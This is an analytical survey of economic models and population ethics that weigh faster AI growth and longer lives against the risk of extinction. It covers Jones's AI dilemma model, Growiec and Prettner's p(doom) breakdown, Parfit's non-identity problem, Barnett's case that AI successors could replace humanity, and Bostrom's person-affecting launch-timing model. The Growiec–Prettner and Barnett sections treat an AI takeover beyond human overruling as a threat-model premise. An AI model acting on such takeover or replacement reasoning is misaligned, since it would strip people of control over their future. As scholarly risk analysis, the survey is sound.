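The planner's willingness to take the one-in-three gamble also depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year of AI brings an expected loss worth 12% of a year's consumption and still adds only 10%, so the planner never switches it on, even with logarithmic utility.

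### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

When η is above 1, Jones's utility function has a ceiling. With η at 2 it is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Welfare is 6 at today's consumption, 6.5 at twice as much and 6.9 at ten times as much, and it never passes 7. Jones sets the welfare of the dead at zero, so extinction would take 6 units a year from each person, while infinite wealth would add only 1. In the terms of the last section, infinite wealth multiplies today's welfare by only 7/6. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a large enough increase in consumption can make up for any risk short of certain extinction.

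In his second model, the planner chooses between using AI permanently and never using it. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and faster with it, but using AI carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. The cut-off is the risk at which the planner is indifferent between the two options.

The cut-off is easy to calculate by hand when η is 2 and AI immediately gives everyone infinite consumption. Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year and that pure time preference minus the birth rate is also 1%. Births add people whose welfare counts and deaths remove them, so the two rates add up, and total welfare at a constant standard of living counts for 2% less each year.

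With AI, welfare is 7 every year, and the future is worth 7/0.02 = 350. Without AI, welfare after t years is 7 − e^(−0.02t). The shortfall from 7 shrinks by 2% a year as people get richer, and the planner also discounts it by 2%, so the future is worth

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325

The planner is indifferent when (1 − δ) × 350 = 325, where δ is now a one-time risk at the start. This gives δ = 25/350, or 7.1%. If AI raised growth to 10% instead of making consumption infinite, its value would be about 342 and the cut-off 4.9%. Nearly all the benefit of infinite wealth therefore comes from getting rich quickly, and the planner won't risk much for it because people would approach the ceiling without AI too.

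The table gives Jones's cut-offs for these cases and for an AI that also doubles the average lifespan.

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With η at 1 or below, the cut-off for infinite consumption is 100%. Jones finds this unappealing and points out that much of economics assumes a higher η. But the median expert in the 2014 survey on discounting chose an η of 1. The same η also describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value, how people feel about ordinary financial risks, and how willing humanity should be to risk its existence. Evidence about the first two may be a poor guide to the third.

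The ceiling is also open to question. Houlden relays economist Philip Trammell's argument that new products raise the best life money can buy. A thousand years ago, for example, no amount of money could have bought antibiotics. If AI raised the ceiling in the worked example from 7 to 10, the future with AI would be worth 500 and the cut-off would rise from 7.1% to 35%. It would rise by less if ordinary progress were going to raise the ceiling anyway.

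### Longer lives

If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. Welfare with AI then effectively counts for 1.5% less each year rather than 2%, and the future is worth 7/0.015, or about 467. The cut-off rises to 1 − 325/467, or 30%.

The ceiling on welfare limits how good a year can be, but not how many years people live. Infinite wealth adds one unit of welfare to a year a person would have lived anyway, whereas an extra year of life adds all 7 units. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units", since both change people's chance of being alive.

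Part of this gain comes from having more people, because Jones holds births per person constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. This effect is very large for a planner who puts more weight on the distant future. When Jones lowers time preference net of births from 1% to −0.45%, the cut-off for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, but the cut-off when AI also halves mortality rises from 30% to 91%.

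So a planner who cares a great deal about later generations would accept probable extinction for the sake of longer lives. Jones argues that this doesn't depend on endless population growth. In his example, the same number of people are born every year and the planner doesn't discount the future. Doubling lifespans then doubles the population, which justifies an extinction risk of up to 50%.

Houlden describes a version of the model that separates the rate at which people discount their own later years from the rate at which the planner discounts later generations. If people discount their own lives by 1% a year, infinite wealth and a doubled lifespan justify an extinction risk of about 25% when η is high. In this version, a longer life is worth proportionally the same in every generation, and greater concern for distant generations no longer raises the acceptable risk towards 91%.

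All these figures compare AI with a world in which the death rate never falls. If ordinary medical research would eventually achieve the same gains, the cut-offs would be lower.

### Ordinary growth, pauses and population

Jones's first model assumes that growth stops when the planner switches the AI off, which makes AI look more valuable than it is. Houlden instead lets consumption keep growing by 2% a year. When η is 1.01, this change cuts the optimal length of AI use from 37 years to 15. When η is 2 and AI brings 10% growth with a 1% yearly extinction risk, the first moment of AI use is worthwhile only if the planner discounts welfare by more than 7% a year.

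Houlden also adds the pauses for safety research described in the last section. If research lowers the yearly risk by 10% a year, a 1% risk falls to 0.6% after five years and to 0.27% after 13. The planner responds to lower risk by running the AI for longer. In Jones's first model with η at 2, the planner takes nearly all the benefit of safer AI as extra growth. At a yearly risk of 0.27%, the planner would use AI for about 17 years, compared with 4.5 years at 1%. The total risk would still be about 4.5%, but consumption would end up more than five times today's level instead of 1.57 times.

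A pause could also help people learn whether the AI is dangerous, which Houlden's model leaves out.

*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a post on the blog Splitting Infinity, objects that an AI capable of doubling lifespans could surely change birth rates too, and might create digital minds whose welfare counts. The post therefore assumes that AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, which increases the acceptable risk from 30% in the original model to 52%.

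This happens because the planner takes the total view and values each additional person as much as the one before. Sufficiently fast population growth could then justify any risk, and a society that kept taking such gambles would eventually go extinct. The post considers two remedies. Making welfare depend on the logarithm of the population lowers the acceptable risk to 36%, and making the value of each additional person fall even faster lowers it to 8%. In the second case, extra people add almost no value, so the acceptable risk is close to Jones's own cut-off for infinite consumption alone.

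The logarithm's value depends on whether we count people singly or in billions. This causes a technical problem when we compare a population with extinction, which the model values at zero, but not when we compare populations with each other.

### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

In Jones's second model, extinction happens at the start or not at all. *The Economics of p(doom)* (revised April 2026) also covers dangers that emerge later. Growiec and Prettner argue in it that explosive growth would require an AI takeover, in which AI systems make the important economic, political and military decisions and people can no longer overrule them. If people kept control, their slower decisions would hold growth back.

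They break the danger down into four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance that people develop AI that does every economically valuable task better than they do, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. After a takeover, p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the beginning. If they don't, p₄ is the chance that it fails to correct its goals when circumstances change. The chance of doom is then

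p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each probability is one half, this comes to 19%. The second term covers slow failures, such as pollution whose dangers become clear only after the AI's goals are fixed.

Growiec and Prettner compare an AI takeover that makes consumption grow by 30% a year with a world where it grows by 1.75%. The table shows the highest extinction risk a planner would accept for the faster growth when ρ is 3%.

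| η | Largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

They prefer an η of 1.5. With that value, the two columns give almost the same condition, because at a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28% of the discounted future. That date depends heavily on the discount rate, and with ρ at 0.2% it is more than 3,500 years away. If the yearly danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner rejects the takeover unless the link between the two is too weak for their calculations to detect.

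These cut-offs are far lower than Jones's, mainly because of how Growiec and Prettner scale welfare. They set zero welfare at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. With η at 1.5, people are then within 0.5% of the highest possible welfare, so no amount of growth could justify a risk above 0.5%. The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, about 70 times the six years in Jones's model. With Jones's figure, the cut-off would be about 16% rather than 0.28%, so their conclusion that AI must be almost completely safe depends on this much higher value of life.

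Their case for spending on safety is much more robust. They assume that nobody can stop AI and ask what share of consumption people would give up, every year forever, to remove the danger completely. They use an η of 1 because with a higher η the planner would either refuse AI or give up nearly everything. With 30% growth and ρ at 3%, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption. Using Jones's value of life would lower that only to about 80%.

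Giving up seven-eighths of consumption is easier to justify in an economy growing by 30% a year, because people would be back at their starting level in about seven years. Much smaller risks also justify large sacrifices. If there is a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance after 50 years, removing both risks is worth about 25% of consumption. Removing a yearly risk that never exceeds one in a million is worth about 1%.

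Growiec and Prettner contrast these figures with an estimate that people spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and they call the underinvestment colossal. Spending has probably risen since then, but it is very unlikely to have reached 1% of world consumption. The comparison's weakness is that they put a price on complete safety without asking how much safety the money could buy, a question Jones takes up in his 2025 paper.

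### One planner and many generations

Adding up everyone's welfare, as a single planner does, hides disagreements between generations. In the worked example with η at 2, infinite consumption raises welfare to 7 in every year. People living this year would go from 6 to 7, so counting only that year's welfare, they would accept an extinction risk of up to 14%. People living a century from now would already have a welfare of about 6.86 without AI, so they would accept less than 2%.

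The planner's 7.1% cut-off for extinction risk is a weighted average of the cut-offs for every year. People living about 35 years from now or later have lower cut-offs. If never existing counts as a loss to them, a gamble at 7.1% benefits people now and harms people later, even though the planner considers it fair. A lower discount rate gives later people more weight in the average, which is why Jones's cut-off falls to 3.1% when he lowers the rate and AI doesn't lengthen lives.

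For the same reason, rich and poor people alive today disagree about how much risk to accept. In Jones's first model with η at 2, someone who consumes half the American average would want to run AI for about 11 years, at a total extinction risk of 11%, while someone who consumes twice the average would not run it at all. Both face the same risk of extinction, but the poorer person's reason for accepting it disappears if the growth goes to other people.

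Growiec and Prettner add that no planner will make the actual decision. A few political leaders and chief executives probably will, and they may be unusually willing to take risks or feel that their rivals leave them no choice. A low η might therefore predict what happens better than it describes what most people want.

Jones notes that his planner, who adds up welfare, is indifferent between a tenth of the population dying and a 10% chance of human extinction, because each person has a 10% chance of death in both cases. In his second model, the expected number of later people is also the same, since a population that starts a tenth smaller stays a tenth smaller. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that this could justify lower cut-offs than his.

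## Does it matter that future people might never exist?

Jones's planner counts the welfare of people who would never be born after an extinction, as well as that of people who live but are poorer. Many people find this odd, because people who are never born cannot miss the lives they would have had. But a similar doubt applies to slower progress. Slowing AI would change who is born, so the people born afterwards could not say that faster progress would have made them richer, because they would not have existed.

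### The non-identity problem

Parfit made this puzzle famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if your parents had conceived a child a month later, they would have had somebody else. Even small changes to people's lives therefore soon change who is born. Parfit asked how many people could truthfully claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways or cars. If AI changes daily life as much as railways did, the world might contain entirely different people after a few generations of fast AI progress than after a few generations of slow progress.

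In one of Parfit's examples, a community uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them. People live slightly better for about two centuries and then much worse, though their lives are still worth living. The choice looks bad, yet it is hard to name anyone it is bad for, because the people who suffer the shortage would never have existed if the community had conserved.

Suppose governments slow AI, and a woman born in 2110 has half the income that would have been typical under faster progress. In that faster world, her parents would probably never have met, and she would not have been born. If her life is worth living, the slowdown has not made her worse off. The same reasoning applies to the descendants of people who survive a collapse, since they would owe their existence to it. After an extinction, nobody would be left to complain. The clear exceptions are people already alive,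 whom a slowdown or a disaster could make worse off.

Parfit thought it should make no moral difference whether a choice affects particular people or changes which people are born. He compared two medical programmes, each of which would let 1,000 more children a year be born healthy instead of disabled. One treats women who are already pregnant, so it helps particular children. The other advises women to postpone conception for two months, so they have different children, who are healthy. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile. He proposed that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived.

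This principle supports the claim about slower progress as long as the population would be about the same size either way. The woman's poverty counts, although she could not have escaped it. But the principle doesn't cover extinction, which reduces how many people live. Unlike the objection to slower progress, the claim that the missing lives are a loss needs a further premise, such as that adding happy people makes the world better.

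Contractualists judge an action by whether anyone could reasonably object to the principle behind it. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue that nothing in this view requires ignoring people who might never exist, although it might seem to. A contractualist who gives such people no weight therefore has to defend that choice separately.

### One example under six views

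Suppose each generation has 10 billion people, and lifetime welfare is measured on a scale where zero is a life no better for the person than no life at all. On a fast course, AI carries a 10% risk of extinction, and everyone born afterwards has a welfare of 20. On a slow course, the risk is 5%, but the first generation has a welfare of only 18, and later generations catch up to 20. Extinction, if it happens, comes before any of these people are born. The example leaves out the people alive today, whose deaths matter on every view in the table.

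On the total view, the fast course is better if humanity would last only one more generation. Its expected welfare, in billions of units, is 0.9 × 10 × 20 = 180, compared with 0.95 × 10 × 18 = 171 for the slow course. Over 100 generations the slow course is better, by 18,981 to 18,000, because only the first generation loses 2 units per person, while extinction would remove every generation. The slow course is already better over two generations, by 361 to 360.

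| View | What counts as a loss from slower growth | What counts as a loss from extinction | One generation | 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | All the welfare people miss | All the welfare in the missing lives | Fast | Slow |
| Critical level of 5 | All the welfare people miss | Welfare above 5 in each missing life | Fast | Slow |
| Average, if past lives averaged 10 | A lower average | A missed chance to raise the average | Fast | Slow |
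| Wide person-affecting | Lower welfare for whoever exists | Nothing | Fast | Fast |
| Narrow person-affecting | Nothing, if different people are born | Nothing | No preference | No preference |
| Asymmetry, if all lives are happy | Nothing by itself | Nothing | No preference | No preference |

### Views on which extra lives can add value

The best-known difficulty for the total view is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with a welfare of 20 each have a total of 200 billion units. A population of 2.1 trillion whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.1 each, has 210 billion, so the total view ranks it higher. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes one way to avoid this conclusion, which is to treat some goods, such as autonomy or artistic creativity, as so valuable that no amount of minor pleasure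 can outweigh them.

The total view also counts the welfare of animals. Human survival displaces many wild animals, which is a loss if their lives are worth living. It may also create billions of bad lives, if farmed chickens have lives worse than nothing. Mogensen doesn't claim to know how these effects add up, but they could change how much human extinction matters on the total view, and perhaps whether it counts as a loss.

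Critical-level views avoid the repugnant conclusion by requiring a life to reach a certain level of welfare, c, before adding it makes the world better. In the example, the slow course then comes out ahead if humanity lasts for more than

38/(20 − c)

generations. That means three generations if c is 5, eight if c is 15, and 39 if c is 19. If c is above 20, every life in the example counts against survival and the view favours extinction.

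These views have an unpleasant implication of their own, since they can count adding one miserable person as less bad than adding many people whose lives are worth living. If c is 5, adding twenty people with a welfare of 4 counts as a loss of 20 units, while adding one person at −10 counts as a loss of only 15. These views may also imply that some futures full of digital minds are bad. Mogensen discusses the economist Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy run by copies of human minds, many of which would exist for only minutes or hours to do a single task. Even if such short lives were pleasant, they would probably fall below the critical level.

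The average view ranks outcomes by welfare per person, so the value of survival depends on how well earlier people's lives went. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average welfare of 10. One more generation at 20 would raise the average to 10.9, and 100 generations would raise it to 19.1. Once the risks are included, the fast course is better if we count one future generation, and the slow course is better if we count 100. But if past lives had averaged 25, future people would lower the average, and extinction would be better than survival on this view.

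Parfit illustrated the objection with a world where most people are in torment. Adding new people who would suffer slightly less than the rest would raise the average, so it would be an improvement on the average view. In a survey by Mogensen and his colleagues, people tended to make the same judgement when comparing concrete examples, but to reject it when asked the question abstractly. If animals count as well, the average depends on billions of years of wild creatures' lives, and perhaps on life on other planets. Deciding how fast to develop AI would then require studying how well dinosaurs lived, which seems strange.

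### *Astronomical Waste*

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with an argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars whose energy is going to waste. If people could one day settle around them, with 10 billion people to a star, the region could hold 10²³ people at a time. Each second of delay would then lose the chance of more than 10 trillion lives.

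The figure would be far higher if a civilisation used the energy to run simulated minds. Bostrom assumes that computers could extract 10⁴² operations per second from each star and a human mind needs about 10¹⁷. That gives 10³⁸ lives per century of delay, or about 10²⁹ per second. On the total view, then, slower progress can also prevent possible people from existing, seemingly on an enormous scale.

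Bostrom argues that this reasoning favors caution instead. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people could realistically cause last years or decades. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. If the future would last a billion years and each year were equally valuable, a one-point reduction would be worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion.

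The ten-million-year figure depends on the discount rate as well as the total view. Bostrom allows for some discounting, but a constant pure time preference of just 0.1% a year leaves almost no value in the years on which the figure depends. At that rate, in the earlier model of now or later, cutting the risk from 10% to 9% justified a delay of about 12 years. The figure also assumes that humanity can expect to last for an extremely long time if it survives the present danger, which the philosopher David Thorstad disputes.

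He then considers a person-affecting view, on which our duties are mainly to people who exist or will exist. Extinction would cut an average of perhaps 40 years from the lives of the 6 billion people then alive. He puts this in roughly the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so on this view preventing extinction is very important but does not override everything else.

Speed becomes more attractive if some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from a space-faring civilisation. Advanced medicine might let them live for millions or billions of years if it arrived before they died of old age. Bostrom thinks it would be unwise to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs coming in time below 1%. He argues that a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, but that someone with a person-affecting view has to balance the danger of extinction against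 deaths from ageing. He returned to this trade-off in 2026.

### Views on which extra lives add nothing

On the narrow person-affecting view, only people who would exist whichever course we choose can be made worse off. This removes most of the dispute, because the view ignores both the generations who would never be born after a catastrophe and the lower incomes that slower progress would leave to people born in 2110. The main difficulty with the view is that, for the same reason, it gives us no reason to object to using up the world's resources and leaving later people with hard lives, as long as those lives are worth living and those people would not otherwise have existed.

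Wide person-affecting views are meant to condemn that choice while keeping the idea that nobody loses by never existing. One version compares the different people who would exist on each course as though they were the same people. In the example, it counts the drop from 20 to 18 as a loss and extinction as no loss, so it favours the fast course whether we consider one generation or 100. Parfit used "wide" for another version, on which a person can benefit from being brought into existence. If we simply add up such benefits, that version gives the same verdicts as the total view.

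The first version is hard to state consistently. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child with a welfare of 5, or a different child with a welfare of 6. If adding a happy child leaves the world exactly as good as before, then having either child is exactly as good as having none, so having one is exactly as good as having the other. But the view was meant to imply that having the child with 6 is better. Its defenders can reply that having a child is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as having none. Mogensen uses cases like these to explain the philosopher John Broome's objection to this reply.

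| Outcome | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

C seems better than B, since it has the same people, more welfare and perfect equality. If adding Ben is neutral, B is not worse than A, so C is not worse than A either. Yet C differs from A only in that Ann loses a unit, which is bad, and Ben exists, which was supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it can stop a real loss from making an outcome worse. In the AI case, the extra chance that later generations exist might stop the first generation's loss of 2 units per person from making the slow course worse. The fast course would then no longer be better, and the two courses would be incomparable.

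In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) accepts neutrality about adding happy people only when no other available outcome would be better for those people. Bringing about B when C is possible would not meet this condition, because Ben could have had 4. The condition helps when the same person could have had a better life, but the non-identity problem is hard because the better life would usually belong to someone else.

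### Happy and miserable lives

Many people think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but suffering, but see no similar duty to create a happy one. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. Some of the billions of future people will be miserable. If their misery counts against the future and everyone else's happiness counts for nothing, the asymmetry seems to lead to the alarming conclusion that extinction would be an improvement. If one person in a hundred in the example had a welfare of −10, each generation would count as a loss of 1 billion units, and this reading of the asymmetry would favour whichever course had the higher extinction risk.

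Mogensen argues that this conclusion doesn't follow. The argument for it relies on the assumption that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall, and the case of Ann and Ben gives anyone who accepts neutrality a reason to reject that assumption. He then introduces a third person, Cara. Adding Ben and Cara at 1 each is neutral. Giving Ben −1 and Cara 5 instead is plausibly better, because Cara gains more than Ben loses. So adding one miserable and one happy life need not make the world worse.

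If adding happy people neutralises the harm of some misery, the same greediness may mean that it also neutralises whatever else is good about human survival. Someone who holds the asymmetry may then be unable to say that extinction would be either better or worse than survival, which gives little help in choosing how fast to build AI.

Frick defends the asymmetry with an analogy to promises. People ought to keep their promises, but they have no reason to make promises just to keep them. Likewise, we have reason to make people happy if they exist, but no reason to create people just to make them happy. *Against conditional beneficence* objects that Frick assumes the asymmetry instead of arguing for it. If a person's suffering in a possible world can count against creating that world, their flourishing could just as well count in its favour. The analogy describes the asymmetry clearly, but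 it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks we have reason to create a life because it would be happy.

### Reasons to want humanity to survive

People who reject the total view can still have strong reasons to prevent extinction. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) argues that humanity has value for its own sake and that trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. The philosopher Fanciullo interprets this as the claim that humanity is valuable in the way natural wonders, great works of art and cultures are. Someone who loves a great painting wants it to survive, but doesn't conclude that the world needs as many paintings as possible.

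This fits how many people feel, since they want humanity to go on without wanting the largest possible population. It also treats the two losses differently, because humanity can survive a century of slower growth. In the example, Frick's reason supports the slow course even over a single generation, but somebody still has to judge whether five points of extra safety are worth the first generation's loss, and the number of possible future lives cannot settle that.

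Mogensen doubts that this argument supports survival as firmly as its defenders think. If someone also accepts neutrality about adding happy people, greediness could cancel out the value of survival. Humanity is also capable of great evil. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Anyone who wants to conserve valuable things for their own sake should also object to humanity's destruction of species and ecosystems.

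The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to care whether future people exist that is based on the lives of people already alive. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines that you will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after your death. In a second scenario, everyone becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but nobody else is born. He suspects that many people would lose interest in much of what they do. A scientist might see little point in research that would take decades to produce results, and even activities with no obvious link to the future, such as writing novels, might seem less worthwhile.

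If Scheffler is right, part of the loss from extinction falls on people who already exist, because their projects depend on others carrying them on. That loss could be large even if possible people don't matter morally. Slower growth does much less damage of this kind, since a medical researcher's work can still help people who are poorer than they might have been. But people who didn't see extinction coming would not despair beforehand, although their unfinished projects would still fail. The loss Scheffler describes is also far smaller than Bostrom's estimates, because it falls only on people living before extinction.

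### Could AI successors replace humanity?

The argument so far assumes that extinction leaves nothing of value. Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI largely because of its benefits to people now alive, argues that this confuses an AI takeover with an asteroid strike. An asteroid might end civilisation on Earth, but AI systems that killed or replaced humanity might build a vast civilisation of their own, with lives as valuable as ours. A utilitarian who adds up welfare impartially has no basic reason to prefer human welfare, so Barnett concludes that the usual case for delaying AI depends on an unstated preference for the human species.

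He agrees that it would be terrible for everyone alive to die, but he also compares the replacement of humans by AI systems to the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next, in which everybody dies too. The comparison is weak when applied to living people. An 80-year-old who dies of old age has had a full life, while a takeover might kill children, and parents usually hope their children will outlive them.

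The worked example shows how much Barnett would have to establish. Suppose that after human extinction, AI successors would produce a fraction *a* of the value that humanity would have produced over 100 generations. On the total view, the fast course is then worth 18,000 + 2,000*a* and the slow course 18,981 + 1,000*a*, so the fast course is better only if *a* is above about 98%. Successors whose future was half as good as ours would halve the loss from extinction, but the slow course would still be better. If we expected their future to be just as good as ours, avoiding extinction would no longer justify the first generation's loss.

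The most direct reply is that AI systems may not be conscious or have any welfare. If so, even an active and inventive AI civilisation would have no value on the total view. Barnett answers that many people who worry about extinction also expect advanced AI to be conscious. He also thinks companies will have economic reasons to build systems that act like people and have complex preferences. But a system can pursue goals without feeling anything, so those preferences might not be the kind that matter morally. Uncertainty about this lowers the expected value of a.

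Critics also argue that AI successors would probably care about different things than we do, whereas later human generations will share our genes and much of our culture, so they are likely to value much of what we value. Barnett replies that people will shape AI systems through human data and training, and that we know too little to say whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than ours. If we had no more reason to expect a worse civilisation than a better one, a might be close to 1. But an AI takeover would follow a failure to make AI do what its makers intended, which is some evidence that it would not produce what we hope for.

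Another critic argues from what living people want. A couple may prefer having a baby to acquiring a robot, and they owe nothing to a robot that nobody builds. Similarly, people may want humanity to continue but have no such wish for AI descendants. Barnett doubts that this wish is very strong, because people save little for distant generations. Low savings are poor evidence, since one family's savings have almost no effect on whether humanity survives.

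The word "humanity" may also include some artificial successors. Mogensen considers computer copies of human minds that keep human psychologies, and suggests that many people would not regard a world of them as human extinction. He also suggests judging successors by how their values developed from ours and whether people could endorse each change. By that standard, AI systems that people chose to hand the future to might count as continuing humanity, while systems that took it by force would have a much weaker claim.

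### Uncertainty between the views

All of these views have serious problems, so it would be rash to be certain of any of them. One proposal is to use expected value here too, weighting the stakes under each view by the probability that the view is right.

Hedging between moral views sometimes gives a compromise. Someone who is equally confident in the total view and in a critical level of 15 should act roughly as if the critical level were 7.5. In the example, they would favour the slow course if humanity would last at least four generations. Mogensen points out that hedging tends to lower the value assigned to survival, because several serious views give extra weight to bad lives or to inequality, while he knows of nobody who thinks promoting happiness is fundamentally more important than relieving suffering.

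In other cases, the view with the largest stakes determines the choice. Over 100 generations, the total view favours the slow course by 981 units. The wide person-affecting view favours the fast course by only 18 units, because there is a 90% chance that humanity survives on either course, in which case the first generation is 20 units worse off on the slow one. If a unit of welfare counts equally on both views, anyone who gives the total view a probability above 1.8% should choose the slow course. Over 10,000 generations, a probability of about 0.02% is enough, and with Bostrom's numbers, almost any probability above zero is enough.

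Mogensen describes a more general result by Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord. With a large enough background population, additive views such as the total and critical-level views outweigh the average view, even for someone who thinks the average view is much more likely to be right. For example, adding 10 billion people at welfare level 20 to a past population of 100 billion at level 10 raises the average by 0.9, but adding them to 10 trillion people at level 10 raises it by only 0.01. The gain on the total or critical-level view is the same in both cases.

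A review of Ord's work in The New York Review of Books warns that giving the future its full weight risks making people "moral slaves" to it. Moral uncertainty makes the problem worse, because even someone who finds the total view implausible might have to act on it.

One way to avoid this is to rescale the views so that each has equal influence on the choice at hand. With only two options, this means choosing the option whose supporting views have the higher combined probability, so a person 51% confident in the wide view would choose the fast course whatever the total view implied about 10,000 generations. This prevents the largest numbers from dominating, but it also ignores how much is at stake.

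Another option is to deny that value can matter without limit. Mogensen notes that the standard axioms of rational choice, extended to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, require utility to have a maximum and a minimum. Additional lives would then eventually make almost no difference to what a person should choose. How soon that happens would depend on how much good and bad there is in the rest of the universe, a strange feature this approach shares with the average view.

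The enormous numbers can also depend on doubtful forecasts. Parfit argued that a catastrophe that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because only extinction removes all later generations. In *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, Alexandrie and Eden accept the ethics of that argument but question its assumptions that the population would fully recover from anything short of extinction and that saving lives is the cheapest way to increase the long-run population. Permanently expanding the supply of natural resources might increase it more.

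If progress can permanently expand what the world can support, the large number of future people may be a reason for speed as well as for safety. The same is true if slowing down causes any other permanent loss. Suppose the slow course left all 100 generations at 18 instead of only the first. Its expected welfare would be 17,100, compared with 18,000 for the fast course, and adding more generations would widen the gap. The slow course would do better over 100 generations only if later generations recovered about half of the 2 lost units, reaching a welfare of roughly 19. Someone who lets the total view dominate therefore still has to judge how much of the loss from a slowdown would be permanent.

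## What follows if only people alive today count?

*Astronomical Waste* favoured safety over speed because extinction would prevent so many future lives. In February 2026, Bostrom returned to the question with nearly the opposite assumption, that only people who already exist matter. On this narrow person-affecting view, people often do best by accepting a high risk of extinction to get superintelligence soon.

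Everyone alive today is going to die anyway, and about 170,000 people die each day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He therefore rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

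### Forty years or 1,400

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would develop medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such people have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and if that never rose with age, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

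(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

The cut-off stays high even if the assumption about medicine is doubtful. Superintelligence might not find a cure for ageing, the cure might take decades to reach most people, or only the rich might get it. Suppose there is only a 5% chance that success brings 1,400-year lives, and that otherwise it adds 20 years. People would then have 127 years left on average after a successful launch, which still justifies a risk of up to 68%. A large enough gain can outweigh a small probability of getting it, so the 1,400 years have the same effect here as billions of future lives have on the total view.

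The cut-off also depends on the assumption that a failed launch kills everyone painlessly and at once. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, in which case people could accept a higher chance of misalignment. But one commenter on the paper objected that survivors might live in permanent servitude, which could be worse than dying. That possibility would lower the cut-off.

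### Waiting for a safer launch

Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. Each year of research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. Another year of waiting is worthwhile if it improves people's chance of surviving the launch by more than it reduces their chance of living to see it. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate afterwards and r is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

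(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1 in 40 and m₁ at 1 in 1,400. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch once it reaches about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to get there. The table gives his results for other cases.

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Initial risk of 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
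| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay is unnecessary when research is fast and usually pointless when research is very slow. Delays are longest when the initial risk is very high and research is slow but still makes a difference. By comparison, Binder, who counted only humanity's survival, was surprised that it could be rational to accept even a risk of a few percent.

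### Deaths during a delay

On this view, the strongest argument against a false alarm is that people would die during the delay. Most of them would be old or ill people who are already alive and whom an earlier launch might have saved. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 124 million people, or about 1.5% of the world's population, would die during a two-year delay.

If a launch today had a 90% chance of success and would save all of those people, the delay would have to raise the chance of success by about 1.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. A smaller increase would be enough if treatments took years to develop and distribute, because many of those people would die even without the delay.

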